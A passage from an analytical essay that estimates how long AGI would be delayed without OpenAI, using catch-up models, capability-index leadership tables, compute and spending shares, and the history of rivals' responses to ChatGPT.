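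The equation can't show that 0.48 is the speed at which followers copy leaders. Its middle term removes whatever lifted all developers in a category in the same quarter, which would include a discovery by OpenAI that everyone copied at once. Developers also caught up mainly in categories where they were weak, and not particularly where a rival was unusually strong, which fits developers fixing their own weaknesses at least as well as it fits imitation. Chance plays a part too, since a model that was unlucky in one category will tend to look better there next time, though Raman and colleagues found that such noise couldn't explain the whole effect. They don't claim to have found a cause, because competition and model development change together.

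### Chinese and open-weight models

The same ECI table gives the lag of developers outside the leading three. The next table lists several models that were the best from China when they came out, each with the first model anywhere to score at least as high. All the Chinese models except Qwen3.7-Max are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

| Chinese model | Developer | Released | Score | First to score as high | Lag in days |
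|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 Jan 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 34 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | Alibaba | 25 Jul 2025 | 144.8 | o3 | 100 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 6 Nov 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 204 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 27 Jan 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 173 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 159 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 16 Jul 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 133 |

R1's lag of 34 days was exceptional. Since late 2025 the best Chinese models have been between four and seven months behind, and OpenAI was first in every row. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American lead at about seven months. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks, so the ECI figures may understate the gap.

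The open-weight lag is short because Chinese companies publish strong models, not because of openness itself. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an American open-weight model from June 2026, scored 143.1, a level Google had passed more than fourteen months earlier.

Transformer estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China. Yet for most of a year Chinese developers have kept pace with a frontier that rises by 14 points a year. They may use their chips far better than American companies do, but it seems more likely that much of their progress comes from what the leaders have already shown to work.

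### Gan's catch-up formula

The important quantity is how fast a follower could go alone. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models this speed separately from the size of the lead. Gan wanted to know how long one country could pause its AI development before another caught up, but the same mathematics applies to two companies.

Each month, the follower's own research moves it forward by a fixed amount a, and diffusion from the leader closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap G. The follower's speed is therefore a + δG. When the leader stops, the gap shrinks and the follower has less to learn from the leader, so its speed falls to little more than a just before the two are level.

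Let u = δG/a, which is how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion for each unit that comes from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. Solving for the time at which the gap reaches zero gives

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

If the follower was keeping pace before the leader stopped, its lag in months was the gap divided by its speed, G/(a + δG), which is the same as u/(δ(1 + u)). Dividing one by the other, δ drops out:

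catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

With no diffusion the ratio is 1, so a two-month lead takes two months to make up. The ratio grows slowly with u. The next table shows what happens when the leader stops with a two-month lead. The last two columns, which go beyond Gan's own examples, give the delay to AGI if it was twelve months of work away at the old pace when the leader stopped. In the first of these, the follower's own research stays at a constant speed. In the second, everyone's research capacity doubles each year, as Gan assumes it will because of growing computing power.

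| u | Follower's progress from diffusion | Catch-up time | Follower's speed afterwards | Delay, constant speed | Delay, capacity doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.8 months | 50% of before | 15 months | about 7 months |
| 4 | 80% | 4.0 months | 20% of before | 52 months | about 18 months |
| 16 | 94% | 6.0 months | 6% of before | 198 months | about 36 months |

In all three rows the follower is two months behind, and a chart of benchmark scores would look the same. If the leader stopped, the time the follower took to catch up would differ by only about three months between the first row and the last. Yet the delay to AGI ranges from seven months to three years, even on the milder assumption. A short lead is therefore compatible both with a leader who hardly matters and with one the field depends on heavily. People who cite OpenAI's 47-day lead as proof that it is replaceable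 are assuming that u is small.

The delays leave out any staff or chips that the follower takes over from the leader, so they apply better to a leader that pauses than to one that goes bankrupt. They also leave out any speedup in the follower's own research, though a company with nobody left to learn from would probably put more of its people on exploratory work.

No one has measured u for OpenAI's rivals. Gan's main example uses a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, which makes u about 3.9 and means that roughly 80% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. But both inputs are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the result is very sensitive to them. With the same catch-up time, the share from diffusion would be 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

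The Chinese lag allows a rough check on u. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. A country with a tenth of the leader's chips would then manage about 32% of the leader's speed alone and would need to get the other 68% from diffusion to keep pace, so u would be about 2. This calculation assumes the tenfold gap is accurate and ignores differences in skill. The same method can't show how much Anthropic borrows, because Anthropic's computing power is on the same scale as OpenAI's.

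If a leader slows down but still moves at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone, the follower never overtakes it, because the gap settles at a new, smaller size. With u at 4, OpenAI could drop to a fifth of its speed and stay in front. A rival's failure to overtake OpenAI during a partial slowdown therefore would not show that the rival had been slow before.

### Several leaders who learn from one another

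The model has one leader, which learns nothing from anyone behind it. A follower could never overtake a leader that kept working at full speed, because it can borrow from the leader only until it draws level. But Anthropic and Google have taken the record from OpenAI five times.

Some of those changes may only reflect when models were released. If OpenAI releases a model every two months and a rival one month behind releases one halfway between, the rival will sometimes look like the leader. Gemini 3 Pro's lead is harder to explain this way. It beat GPT-5 Pro by 2.8 points, or about ten weeks of progress, although OpenAI released its response 23 days later. Google must have done a lot of work that it couldn't have copied from OpenAI's published models. So Google's and Anthropic's own research probably accounts for a substantial share of their progress.

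Leaders also learn from companies behind them. For example, OpenAI could have read DeepSeek's GRPO paper months before releasing o1. Raman and colleagues also found lasting differences in what developers are good at, so a company that is behind overall can be ahead in something worth copying.

Losing one company delays AGI much less when companies learn from each other than when the others follow a single leader. Suppose three companies each make one different discovery a month and immediately learn the other two's discoveries. Each advances at three discoveries a month and gets two thirds of its progress from the others. If one company stops, the other two still advance at two discoveries a month. A follower that got two thirds of its progress from a single leader would fall to a third of its speed when the leader stopped. If AGI needs twelve more months of work at the old pace, losing the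 single leader delays it by about two years, while losing one of the three companies delays it by six months. The delay is even shorter if the companies often make the same discovery, as several groups did with the scaling results of 2017 to 2020.

So heavy borrowing among the leading companies doesn't make any one of them indispensable. OpenAI would be indispensable if ideas flowed mostly from it to everybody else. The record table is consistent with some imbalance of that kind, as OpenAI was first to most new levels. The next most useful evidence would be how OpenAI's knowledge reaches its rivals, and what they did when OpenAI slowed down.

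### When AI does the research

If Yudkowsky was right about recursive self-improvement, a three-month lead might matter much more once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. OpenAI's models improved faster in 2026, but its lead may not be growing, since its rivals may have sped up just as much.

Gan's full model includes this feedback. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Research becomes ten times as productive over that period, not counting growth in computing power. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months. The first half of the progress takes 15 months and the second half takes three.

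On that path, a constant two-month lead equals about 3% of the total distance at the start and about 40% at the end. The leader could therefore finish when a rival two months behind had covered only about 60% of the distance. Anyone worried about what a company might do with a decisive advantage has reason to care about that gap, even though the rival would finish two months later.

The lead in months, however, can shrink. Under Gan's equations, a rival that starts six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it would finish only about 1.7 months after the leader. The gap in capability grows more than sixfold over the 18 months, but the gap in time shrinks by more than two thirds because the rival also speeds up as its models improve and has more chips at each stage than the leader had. So self-improvement doesn't necessarily make the leader harder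 to catch, and if AGI is the end point, it can make the leader's absence matter less.

Followers that depend on diffusion would fare worse. In Gan's example, they close about a tenth of the gap each month however fast the leader is moving. That is enough to keep up with a slow leader, but not with one that covers half the total distance in three months. A company could widen the gap by keeping its best research models in-house, since rivals could then neither use the models nor learn from their answers. In that case, automated research would move OpenAI further ahead of Chinese developers but leave Anthropic close behind. If Anthropic automated research first, it would lead and OpenAI would be close behind.

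All of this depends on the tenfold gain in productivity and the 18 months, which are assumptions in a scenario. A bottleneck that AI can't speed up, such as the wait for new chips or for long training runs, would slow progress for everyone.

### Who gets there first

The crudest forecast takes each company's chance of having the best public model when AGI arrives to be the share of past days on which it had the best one. Since March 2023, that gives OpenAI 80%, Anthropic 17% and Google 4%. Using only the last twelve months of the count, it gives OpenAI 70%, Anthropic 24% and Google 6%. With OpenAI and Anthropic about level on the ECI in late 2026 and Anthropic ahead on other measures, even odds between those two seem more sensible than either set of figures. Google is an outsider that has led twice, for about three weeks each time.

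These odds assume that AGI will appear as one more record on a public index, but it may not. The first system to qualify might stay inside a company for months, as o3 and Mythos Preview did. Which company gets there first also depends on where the threshold for AGI is set. For those who accepted in September that Astra was AGI, OpenAI got there first, but on Artificial Analysis's index Astra only matched an Anthropic model that was already available.

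Suppose OpenAI and its rival are equally likely to reach AGI first, and the winner will be about three and a half months ahead. Removing OpenAI would delay AGI by that much only in the half of cases where OpenAI would have won, so the average delay would be about seven weeks. Any longer delay would have to come from Anthropic and Google no longer learning from OpenAI or facing pressure from it.

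## How large OpenAI's share of the inputs is and what delay that implies

The delay can also be estimated from OpenAI's share of research inputs. If the field's pace depends on the total amount of research, losing OpenAI would remove its share of that total, regardless of which developer is ahead. At the end of 2025, OpenAI probably had between 23% and 34% of the research computing of the five largest American developers. Converting that share into a delay also requires estimates of how strongly progress depends on inputs and how much of what OpenAI uses would pass to others. Nobody has measured either well. For a milestone three years away, plausible values give delays from two weeks to more than a year.

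### Computing power

OpenAI is the only frontier laboratory that has disclosed its computing capacity over time, measured by the electrical power of the data centres it rents. This was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this capacity into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip, and estimates the number for four other developers in December 2025. The shares in the last column are calculated from the median estimates.

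| Developer | Median, in H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

OpenAI's figure is fairly reliable. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (Epoch AI, 2026) separately estimates 1.64 million, based on the company's $16.3 billion cloud bill for 2025 and the going price of chips. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how their parent companies divide chips between frontier AI and other uses. DeepMind may well have had more computing power than OpenAI. The table leaves out the Chinese developers, so OpenAI's share of the whole frontier is a little lower than 28%.

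OpenAI used only 10–15% of the AI chips running worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five developers together probably used less than half. The rest did work such as ranking social media posts, generating images and running open-weight models. Little of that work brings AGI closer, so OpenAI's share of the five developers' compute is the better guide, and its share of the world's compute is a lower limit.

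OpenAI also uses some of its computing to serve customers rather than to do research. Epoch AI thinks the split was about even in 2025. Leaked accounts suggest that research's share was somewhat larger. OpenAI booked $10.59 billion of payments to Microsoft as research and development, which would be 65% of its cloud bill if all of it paid for computing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives figures which imply that training, research and internal use made up at least 52% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2025 and at least 66% a year later.

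OpenAI's share of the five companies' research computing was 23% if it used half of its computing for research while the other four used two thirds, and 34% if it used 65% while the others used half. Google and Meta might fall outside the range that Anthropic's figures suggest, which would change both percentages.

Anthropic has been catching up since then. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If OpenAI still devotes half of its computing to research and Anthropic two thirds, each now spends between $6 billion and $7 billion a quarter on research computing. OpenAI's share of the world's chips has probably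 grown in 2026, but its lead over Anthropic in research computing may have disappeared.

### Money and staff

OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024, according to leaked audited accounts published in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, which says the Financial Times verified them. It spent $19.18 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). That was about twice Anthropic's total costs that year, which Epoch AI puts at about $9.7 billion based on press reports, including $4.1 billion for research computing.

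Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but by the end of the year it had about 68% as much computing power as OpenAI. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and that it relies heavily on Google's and Amazon's chips, which cost less than Nvidia's. Spending is therefore a poor measure of how much research a company gets done. Outsiders also can't work out OpenAI's share of the whole field's research spending, because they don't know how much of Google's and Meta's budgets goes to frontier AI.

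Research staff are harder to count. Market research firms put OpenAI's total headcount at about twice what the press reports, and neither figure counts researchers separately. According to the press figures, OpenAI's workforce is growing 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic's threefold. OpenAI's share of computing is used here as an estimate of its share of researchers, which could be too high or too low.

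Revenue and user numbers give some idea of who will be able to pay for inputs later. OpenAI serves around a billion people. It took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani* (2026), which summarises investor documents cited by the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter was $17 billion, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The Anthropic figure is firmer because it comes from a stock-market filing.

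OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and to triple its revenue to $105 billion in 2027, according to unnamed insiders who spoke to The Information, as relayed in cash.ch's *OpenAI droht 2026 Mittelabfluss von 45 Milliarden Dollar* (2026). If present trends continue, OpenAI and Anthropic will both take a larger share of the world's chips, and Anthropic will gain on OpenAI.

### The formula

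Suppose the field would reach some milestone in T months with OpenAI at work. Without OpenAI it takes

T / (1 − s(1 − r))^k

Here s is OpenAI's share of the field's research inputs, not the number of months it stood for in D = L + s − g. If other developers take over a fraction r of OpenAI's inputs, the field loses a share s(1 − r) of its total. The exponent k describes how the pace of progress responds to that loss. If the field lost half its inputs, the pace would fall to 50% of its original level with k = 1 and to 71% with k = 0.5.

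This example assumes a milestone 36 months away and uses 25% as a stand-in for OpenAI's share of the inputs. If progress is proportional to inputs (k = 1) and none of OpenAI's inputs pass to others (r = 0), losing OpenAI slows the field to three quarters of its old pace. The milestone then takes 48 months, a delay of 12 months. If progress instead scales with the square root of inputs (k = 0.5), the delay is 5.6 months. If others also take over four fifths of OpenAI's inputs (r = 0.8), with k still at 0.5, the field loses only 5% of its inputs and the delay is 0.9 months.

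So the delay can vary more than tenfold for the same OpenAI share. People who infer OpenAI's importance directly from the size of its data centres in effect assume the first case.

### How strongly progress depends on inputs

The main reason to set k below one is that laboratories duplicate each other's work. Suppose a hundred useful findings could be made this year, and each of four equal laboratories makes half of them, independently and at random. Together they make about 94 different findings. Three laboratories would make about 88, so losing a quarter of the inputs reduces the number of findings by only 7%, which gives a k of 0.24. If each laboratory makes only a tenth of the findings, they rarely overlap. Four laboratories then make about 34 and three make about 27, so k is 0.83.

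The history of OpenAI's main results suggests that its research overlaps a good deal with that of other laboratories. At least three groups found that error falls predictably with scale, and several were working on reasoning before o1. But those were large and fairly obvious targets, and laboratories may overlap much less on the thousands of small findings that make a training run work.

Economists make a similar assumption about whole economies. In growth models that follow Charles Jones's work of the 1990s, new ideas arrive in proportion to research effort raised to a power between zero and one, partly to allow for researchers duplicating each other's work. This exponent is hard to estimate because ideas also get harder to find over time. Doubling the density of computer chips, for instance, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

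However, k should not include rising difficulty, because the remaining steps to AGI are equally hard with or without OpenAI. Difficulty lengthens T in both cases and leaves the percentage delay unchanged.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, again assumes a square root, a power of 0.5, rather than estimating the power. It applies only to computing, in a period when AI systems do much of the research. If OpenAI closed, the field could also lose researchers. If the pace varies with computing to the power 0.5 and with the number of researchers to the power 0.3, losing the same share of both would have the same effect as a k of 0.8. Values of k from about 0.3 to 0.8 all seem defensible.

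### Who would take over OpenAI's chips and people

OpenAI owns very little of the hardware it uses. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and OpenAI rents from several of them. If OpenAI went bankrupt, the owners would have working data centres, already supplied with power, to rent to others.

Other companies would quickly take them. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry wasn't buying enough computing to meet demand, even at record spending. The hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30% in the year to May. Anthropic told investors that it has consistently had more demand than computing. It agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which is equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. In the third quarter it committed $5 billion to short-term capacity, at prices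 well above those of multi-year contracts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

Financing might not hold rivals back either. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that it is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Google could respond without renting chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Matching OpenAI's research computing of December 2025 would have taken about 17% of those chips, though Google would have had to take them from its own services or from paying customers.

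Even if every chip found a buyer, r might not be close to one, because the formula counts only chips that are then used for frontier research. OpenAI's billion users would switch to other chatbots, and the companies that run them would need some of the chips to serve those users. Other chips would go to firms outside the frontier. If all other users of AI chips took OpenAI's in proportion to what they already have, the other four developers would get 31–43% of them. This estimate is conservative, because those developers would probably outbid most other customers.

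OpenAI also spends much more than it earns. Its 2025 research budget exceeded its revenue of $13.07 billion, so investors paid for much of the work. Those investors might back Anthropic instead, or lose confidence in AI and invest elsewhere.

In the short run this matters little for chips, because existing ones will still be used, at a lower price. Over several years, chipmakers would build fewer. Nvidia told shareholders that an "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue through cloud providers.

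Engineers are scarce too, and most of OpenAI's would have job offers within days. But researchers are less productive while they learn another company's code and practices, and teams that split up lose some of their shared knowledge.

An r between 0.4 and 0.8 seems reasonable for a bankruptcy. If OpenAI pauses but keeps its staff and leaves its chips idle, r is zero. If it moves its research chips to serving customers during the pause, r could be a little above zero, because ChatGPT would draw some customers away from rivals, who could then put more of their own chips into research.

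### Why growing computing power shortens the delay

The formula treats the field's inputs as constant, but OpenAI's computing has roughly quadrupled each year. Gan's model allows for this growth. In it, the last stretch before AI surpasses human scientists takes 18 months at full speed. If computing doubles every six months and has an exponent of 0.5, the speed of research at a given level of capability doubles every twelve months.

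If a laboratory halves the computing power it uses for research, its research capacity falls to 71% of what it would have been. If its computing power then stayed constant, the 18 months would become 25.5 months. In Gan's model, the 18 months become only 22.1, because the slower laboratory reaches each stage later, when it has more chips.

Research capacity doubles yearly, so the total research done in T months is proportional to 2^(T/12) − 1, which is 1.83 for T = 18. A laboratory with 71% of that capacity needs T′ months to do the same amount of research, where 2^(T′/12) − 1 = 1.83 × 1.414 = 2.59. This gives T′ = 12 × log₂(3.59) = 22.1 months. The result doesn't depend on how much AI speeds up research as it improves, because both laboratories get the same help at the same stage.

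The same calculation works for the field without OpenAI. The next table gives the delay, in months, to a milestone 36 months away. The first row uses OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing. The other rows use its share among the five developers, which is 28% if all five devote the same proportion of their chips to research, 23% in the low case and 34% in the high case.

| OpenAI's share | k = 1, r = 0 | k = 0.5, r = 0 | k = 0.5, r = 0.8 | k = 0.5, r = 0, computing doubles every six months |
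|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 23% | 10.8 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 28% | 14.0 | 6.4 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 34% | 18.5 | 8.3 | 1.3 | 3.2 |

If OpenAI's share of the inputs is 28%, growth shortens the delay from 6.4 months to 2.5 months. If others also absorb four fifths of OpenAI's inputs, the delay falls to about two weeks.

Growth in computing also puts an upper limit on the delay, whatever the value of k. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a research schedule that would have needed half of a laboratory's computing needs only an eighth if the laboratory starts a year late, because its computing has quadrupled in the meantime. Without OpenAI, the rest of the field has 72% of the old total. If its computing doubles every six months, it reaches the old total after 2.8 months and can repeat the original schedule from then on, 2.8 months late.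 It also gets some research done while catching up, so the delay must be less than 2.8 months.

This makes the uncertainty about k much less important, provided that computing is the input that matters and keeps growing. Researchers take longer to replace than computing. If research staff in the rest of the field grew 1.7-fold a year, as OpenAI's workforce does, replacing a 28% loss would take 7.4 months.

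Computing may not keep quadrupling each year either. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the world's stock of chips by taking a larger share of it. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two start with 20% of the world's AI computing, grow a third faster than the total each year, and reach about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production allows. If the field's computing only doubled each year, the maximum delay would rise from 2.8 months to 5.7.

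None of this applies to a world in which nobody founded OpenAI. The limit takes the growth of computing as given, but ChatGPT helped start the investment that pays for that growth.

### Whether research adds up across laboratories

The formula assumes that all developers' research goes into a common pool. At the other extreme, each laboratory works alone, and only the fastest one affects the date of AGI. Gan's paper on racing laboratories covers both cases. In its main model, each laboratory advances its own frontier with its own computing. In an idealised open-source version, all laboratories publish their findings immediately and advance a shared frontier.

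If laboratories work alone, the delay from closing OpenAI depends on how far it is ahead of the next best laboratory, not on its share of the total. If all of them start from the same point, use their chips equally well and keep the computing ratios of December 2025, and OpenAI would reach AGI in 36 months, then DeepMind would reach it 0.7 months later and Anthropic 2.9 months later. Closing OpenAI would then delay AGI by 0.7 months. If DeepMind weren't competing and half of OpenAI's computing went to Anthropic, Anthropic would reach AGI in 34.7 months, so closing OpenAI would bring AGI forward by 1.3 months.

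In the pooled model, by contrast, OpenAI's closure cannot bring AGI forward. The smallest possible delay is zero, which happens if others take over all of OpenAI's inputs.

The pooled model implies that closing both Meta and xAI would delay AGI by almost as long as closing OpenAI, because together they had 26% of the five developers' computing at the end of 2025, nearly as much as OpenAI. Yet OpenAI has set most of the records on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and neither Meta nor xAI has set any. Either OpenAI gets far more research out of each chip than they do, in which case its share of computing understates its share of research, or the developers' research can't simply be added together as the model assumes.

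The model of separate laboratories, for its part, can't easily explain how the Chinese developers keep pace with so few chips.

The truth must lie somewhere between the two models, and exactly where depends partly on how long a laboratory's findings stay secret. The field is close to a single pool if most findings reach rivals within a couple of months, but closer to a set of separate races if the important ones stay inside the laboratory for a year or more.

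Knowing how often laboratories run the same experiments would also help in estimating the delay. Researchers who have moved between laboratories could describe the overlap, as far as their contracts allow. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, so much of it could have either duplicated other laboratories' work or gone to experiments that they weren't running.

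Finally, the two models could be tested by checking whether the best score rises faster when a laboratory that isn't in the lead adds a lot of computing power. The pooled model implies that it should, while the other model implies no change unless that laboratory takes the lead. Meta's push into frontier AI since late 2025 is a possible test, but its effect is hard to isolate because rivals expanded at the same time.

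### How forecasts represent OpenAI

Because of how they are built, most published forecasts don't estimate how much losing OpenAI would delay progress. The AI Futures Project models a leading company, including its computing power, its staff and the help it gets from its own AI. Removing OpenAI from such a forecast means replacing its inputs with the runner-up's, as in the model of separate laboratories. This moves the forecast by a few months at most, unless the forecaster also assumes that the runner-up had been learning from OpenAI.

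Trend extrapolations treat the field as one developer. METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index track the best model from any company, so a forecaster who extends either trend to 2030 assumes that the companies, as a group, will stay about as productive as they have been.

A forecaster could allow for OpenAI's absence by reducing the slope of the trend. With a share of 28%, k = 0.5 and r = 0, the field would move at 85% of its former pace, and the best score on the Epoch index would at first rise by about 12 points a year instead of 14. The shortfall would take nearly a year and a half to reach three points, the margin of error on a single top model's score. By then, the rest of the field would probably have added several times as much computing as was lost.

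## How OpenAI's releases and former staff speed up its rivals

A rival may spend more or release models sooner because of what OpenAI does. It may also learn from OpenAI's papers, former employees or models' answers. Estimates based on shares of chips and staff leave out these effects because they treat each company's efforts as independent. Closing OpenAI could therefore slow its rivals even if they kept all their chips. In the formula for the delay, s represents these effects.

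### The months after ChatGPT

Google reacted within weeks of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Its managers declared a "code red", or internal emergency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (22 December 2022). Grant and Metz, who had obtained a memo and an audio recording for the New York Times, reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had upended the work of numerous groups. Google moved teams from research, trust and safety and other departments onto new AI products until its conference in May. ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search* reports that Pichai also brought Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, into several strategy meetings.

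Pichai later denied issuing a code red himself, though he accepted that others had probably sent emails announcing one. He confirmed that he was telling teams to move urgently, and said that users' enthusiasm for ChatGPT had surprised him (Search Engine Journal, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Talks Bard & The Future Of Search*).

Google already had LaMDA, which Grant and Metz thought could rival ChatGPT, but it had a commercial reason to wait. Advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue, and people who get a complete answer have little reason to click on an advertisement. In October 2025 Pichai said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", NDTV reported, though he has an interest in making the gap look small. According to PPC Land, he has also called the usual story that Google invented the transformer and failed to use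 it "a bit misunderstood", since Google put the design straight into its search engine.

His account gives reason to think the wait would have been longer. He said Google's chatbot still had many faults and that people would not have accepted it from Google at the time, but that ChatGPT excited him because "the window had shifted". If OpenAI's release made the public more tolerant of faulty chatbots, Google would otherwise have had to fix more of those faults before releasing its own.

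Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that his company had made Google "dance". In April Fortune (2023) relayed a report that Google had gone into a "panic" because Samsung was considering making Bing the default search engine on its phones, and that Google was planning an entirely new AI-powered search engine. Samsung didn't switch to Bing.

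However, Microsoft's spending on OpenAI was not mainly a reaction to ChatGPT. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in 2019, and the Wall Street Journal reported in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, that it was discussing a further investment. Emails released in the American government's antitrust case against Google show that in 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was very worried about Google's lead in AI. That worry helped lead Microsoft to fund the models that later alarmed Google.

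Meta released LLaMA, a language model for researchers, in February 2023, and three days later Mark Zuckerberg announced a new group for generative AI. The group may have been a response to ChatGPT, but Meta estimated that developing LLaMA took about five months on 2,048 Nvidia chips, so work on the model must have begun before ChatGPT appeared.

### Spending before and after

The companies' accounts show their spending on buildings and equipment, in billions of dollars. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its 2023 figure covers the five months before ChatGPT's release and the seven months after.

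| Year | Alphabet (Google) | Microsoft | Meta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 23.5 | 13.9 | 15.7 | 53.1 |
| 2020 | 22.3 | 15.4 | 15.7 | 53.4 |
| 2021 | 24.6 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 64.4 |
| 2022 | 31.5 | 23.9 | 32.0 | 87.4 |
| 2023 | 32.3 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 88.5 |
| 2024 | 52.5 | 44.5 | 39.2 | 136.2 |
| 2025 | 91.4 | 64.6 | 72.2 | 228.2 |

The companies' total spending barely rose in the year after ChatGPT's release, and Meta's fell. But the companies seem to have changed what they bought before they raised their budgets. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $3.6 billion in the quarter ending in January 2023 to $4.3 billion in the next quarter and $10.3 billion in the one after.

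From 2019 to 2022 the three companies' spending grew by about 18% a year. At that rate they would have spent $122 billion in 2024 and $144 billion in 2025. They actually spent 12% more than this in 2024 and 59% more in 2025. On the old trend, spending would have reached the actual 2025 level nearly three years later.

ChatGPT can't have caused all of that. Investors were already excited by programs that generate images and text. In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, the start-ups Stability AI and Jasper each raised more than $100 million. Meta was also already buying large numbers of AI chips in 2022, which Zuckerberg later attributed to competition from TikTok. To avoid another shortage of chips for recommending videos, Meta ordered about twice as many as it needed. The totals also include ordinary cloud computing.

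By 2025 sales of AI models were themselves a reason to invest. Anthropic was on track for $10 billion of annualised revenue that December, more than ten times its 2024 figure, according to the newsletter *OpenAI's Code Red*. Such sales might have led investors to pay for more chips even if a company other than OpenAI had released the first popular chatbot.

Start-up valuations respond faster than data centres, but the early evidence is weak. Meyer (2023) gives a median valuation for generative AI start-ups of $90 million in early 2023, up from $42.5 million in 2022. The 2023 figure comes from nine deals, and different start-ups raised money in the two years, so the median could have doubled even if investors didn't value any individual company more highly.

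### What OpenAI published, and what others stopped publishing

Rivals who wanted to copy ChatGPT could learn much of the method from OpenAI's March 2022 paper on InstructGPT. The paper described how about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's attempts. OpenAI then trained a second model to predict those rankings and used reinforcement learning to make the first model produce answers that the second rated highly. The reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop-days, under 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3 originally, so a company that already had a large language model needed little extra computation to turn it into an assistant. Rivals could also learn the method from Anthropic and DeepMind, which published similar work in 2022.

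OpenAI then became more secretive. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training data, citing competition as well as safety. According to the Washington Post, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff in February 2023 that Google would now share papers only after it had turned the work into products.

ChatGPT increased investment in the field, but it also made companies less willing to share what they learned. That secrecy could slow progress substantially, since OpenAI built its own models on a design that Google had published. Nobody has estimated how much research the secrecy has prevented.

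### Companies that former staff founded

Former OpenAI staff have founded several AI companies. These are some of the better known:

| Company | Founded | Founders from OpenAI | Original aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariant | 2017 | Pieter Abbeel, Peter Chen, Rocky Duan | Warehouse robots |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and others | Safety research on large models |
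| Adept | 2022 | David Luan | AI that operates software |
| Perplexity | 2022 | Aravind Srinivas | Search |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Levy | AI far beyond human ability, with no products before it |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | Mira Murati, John Schulman, Barret Zoph and others | General-purpose models |
| Periodic Labs | 2025 | Liam Fedus | AI for physical science |

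Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. Of these companies, only Anthropic has set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

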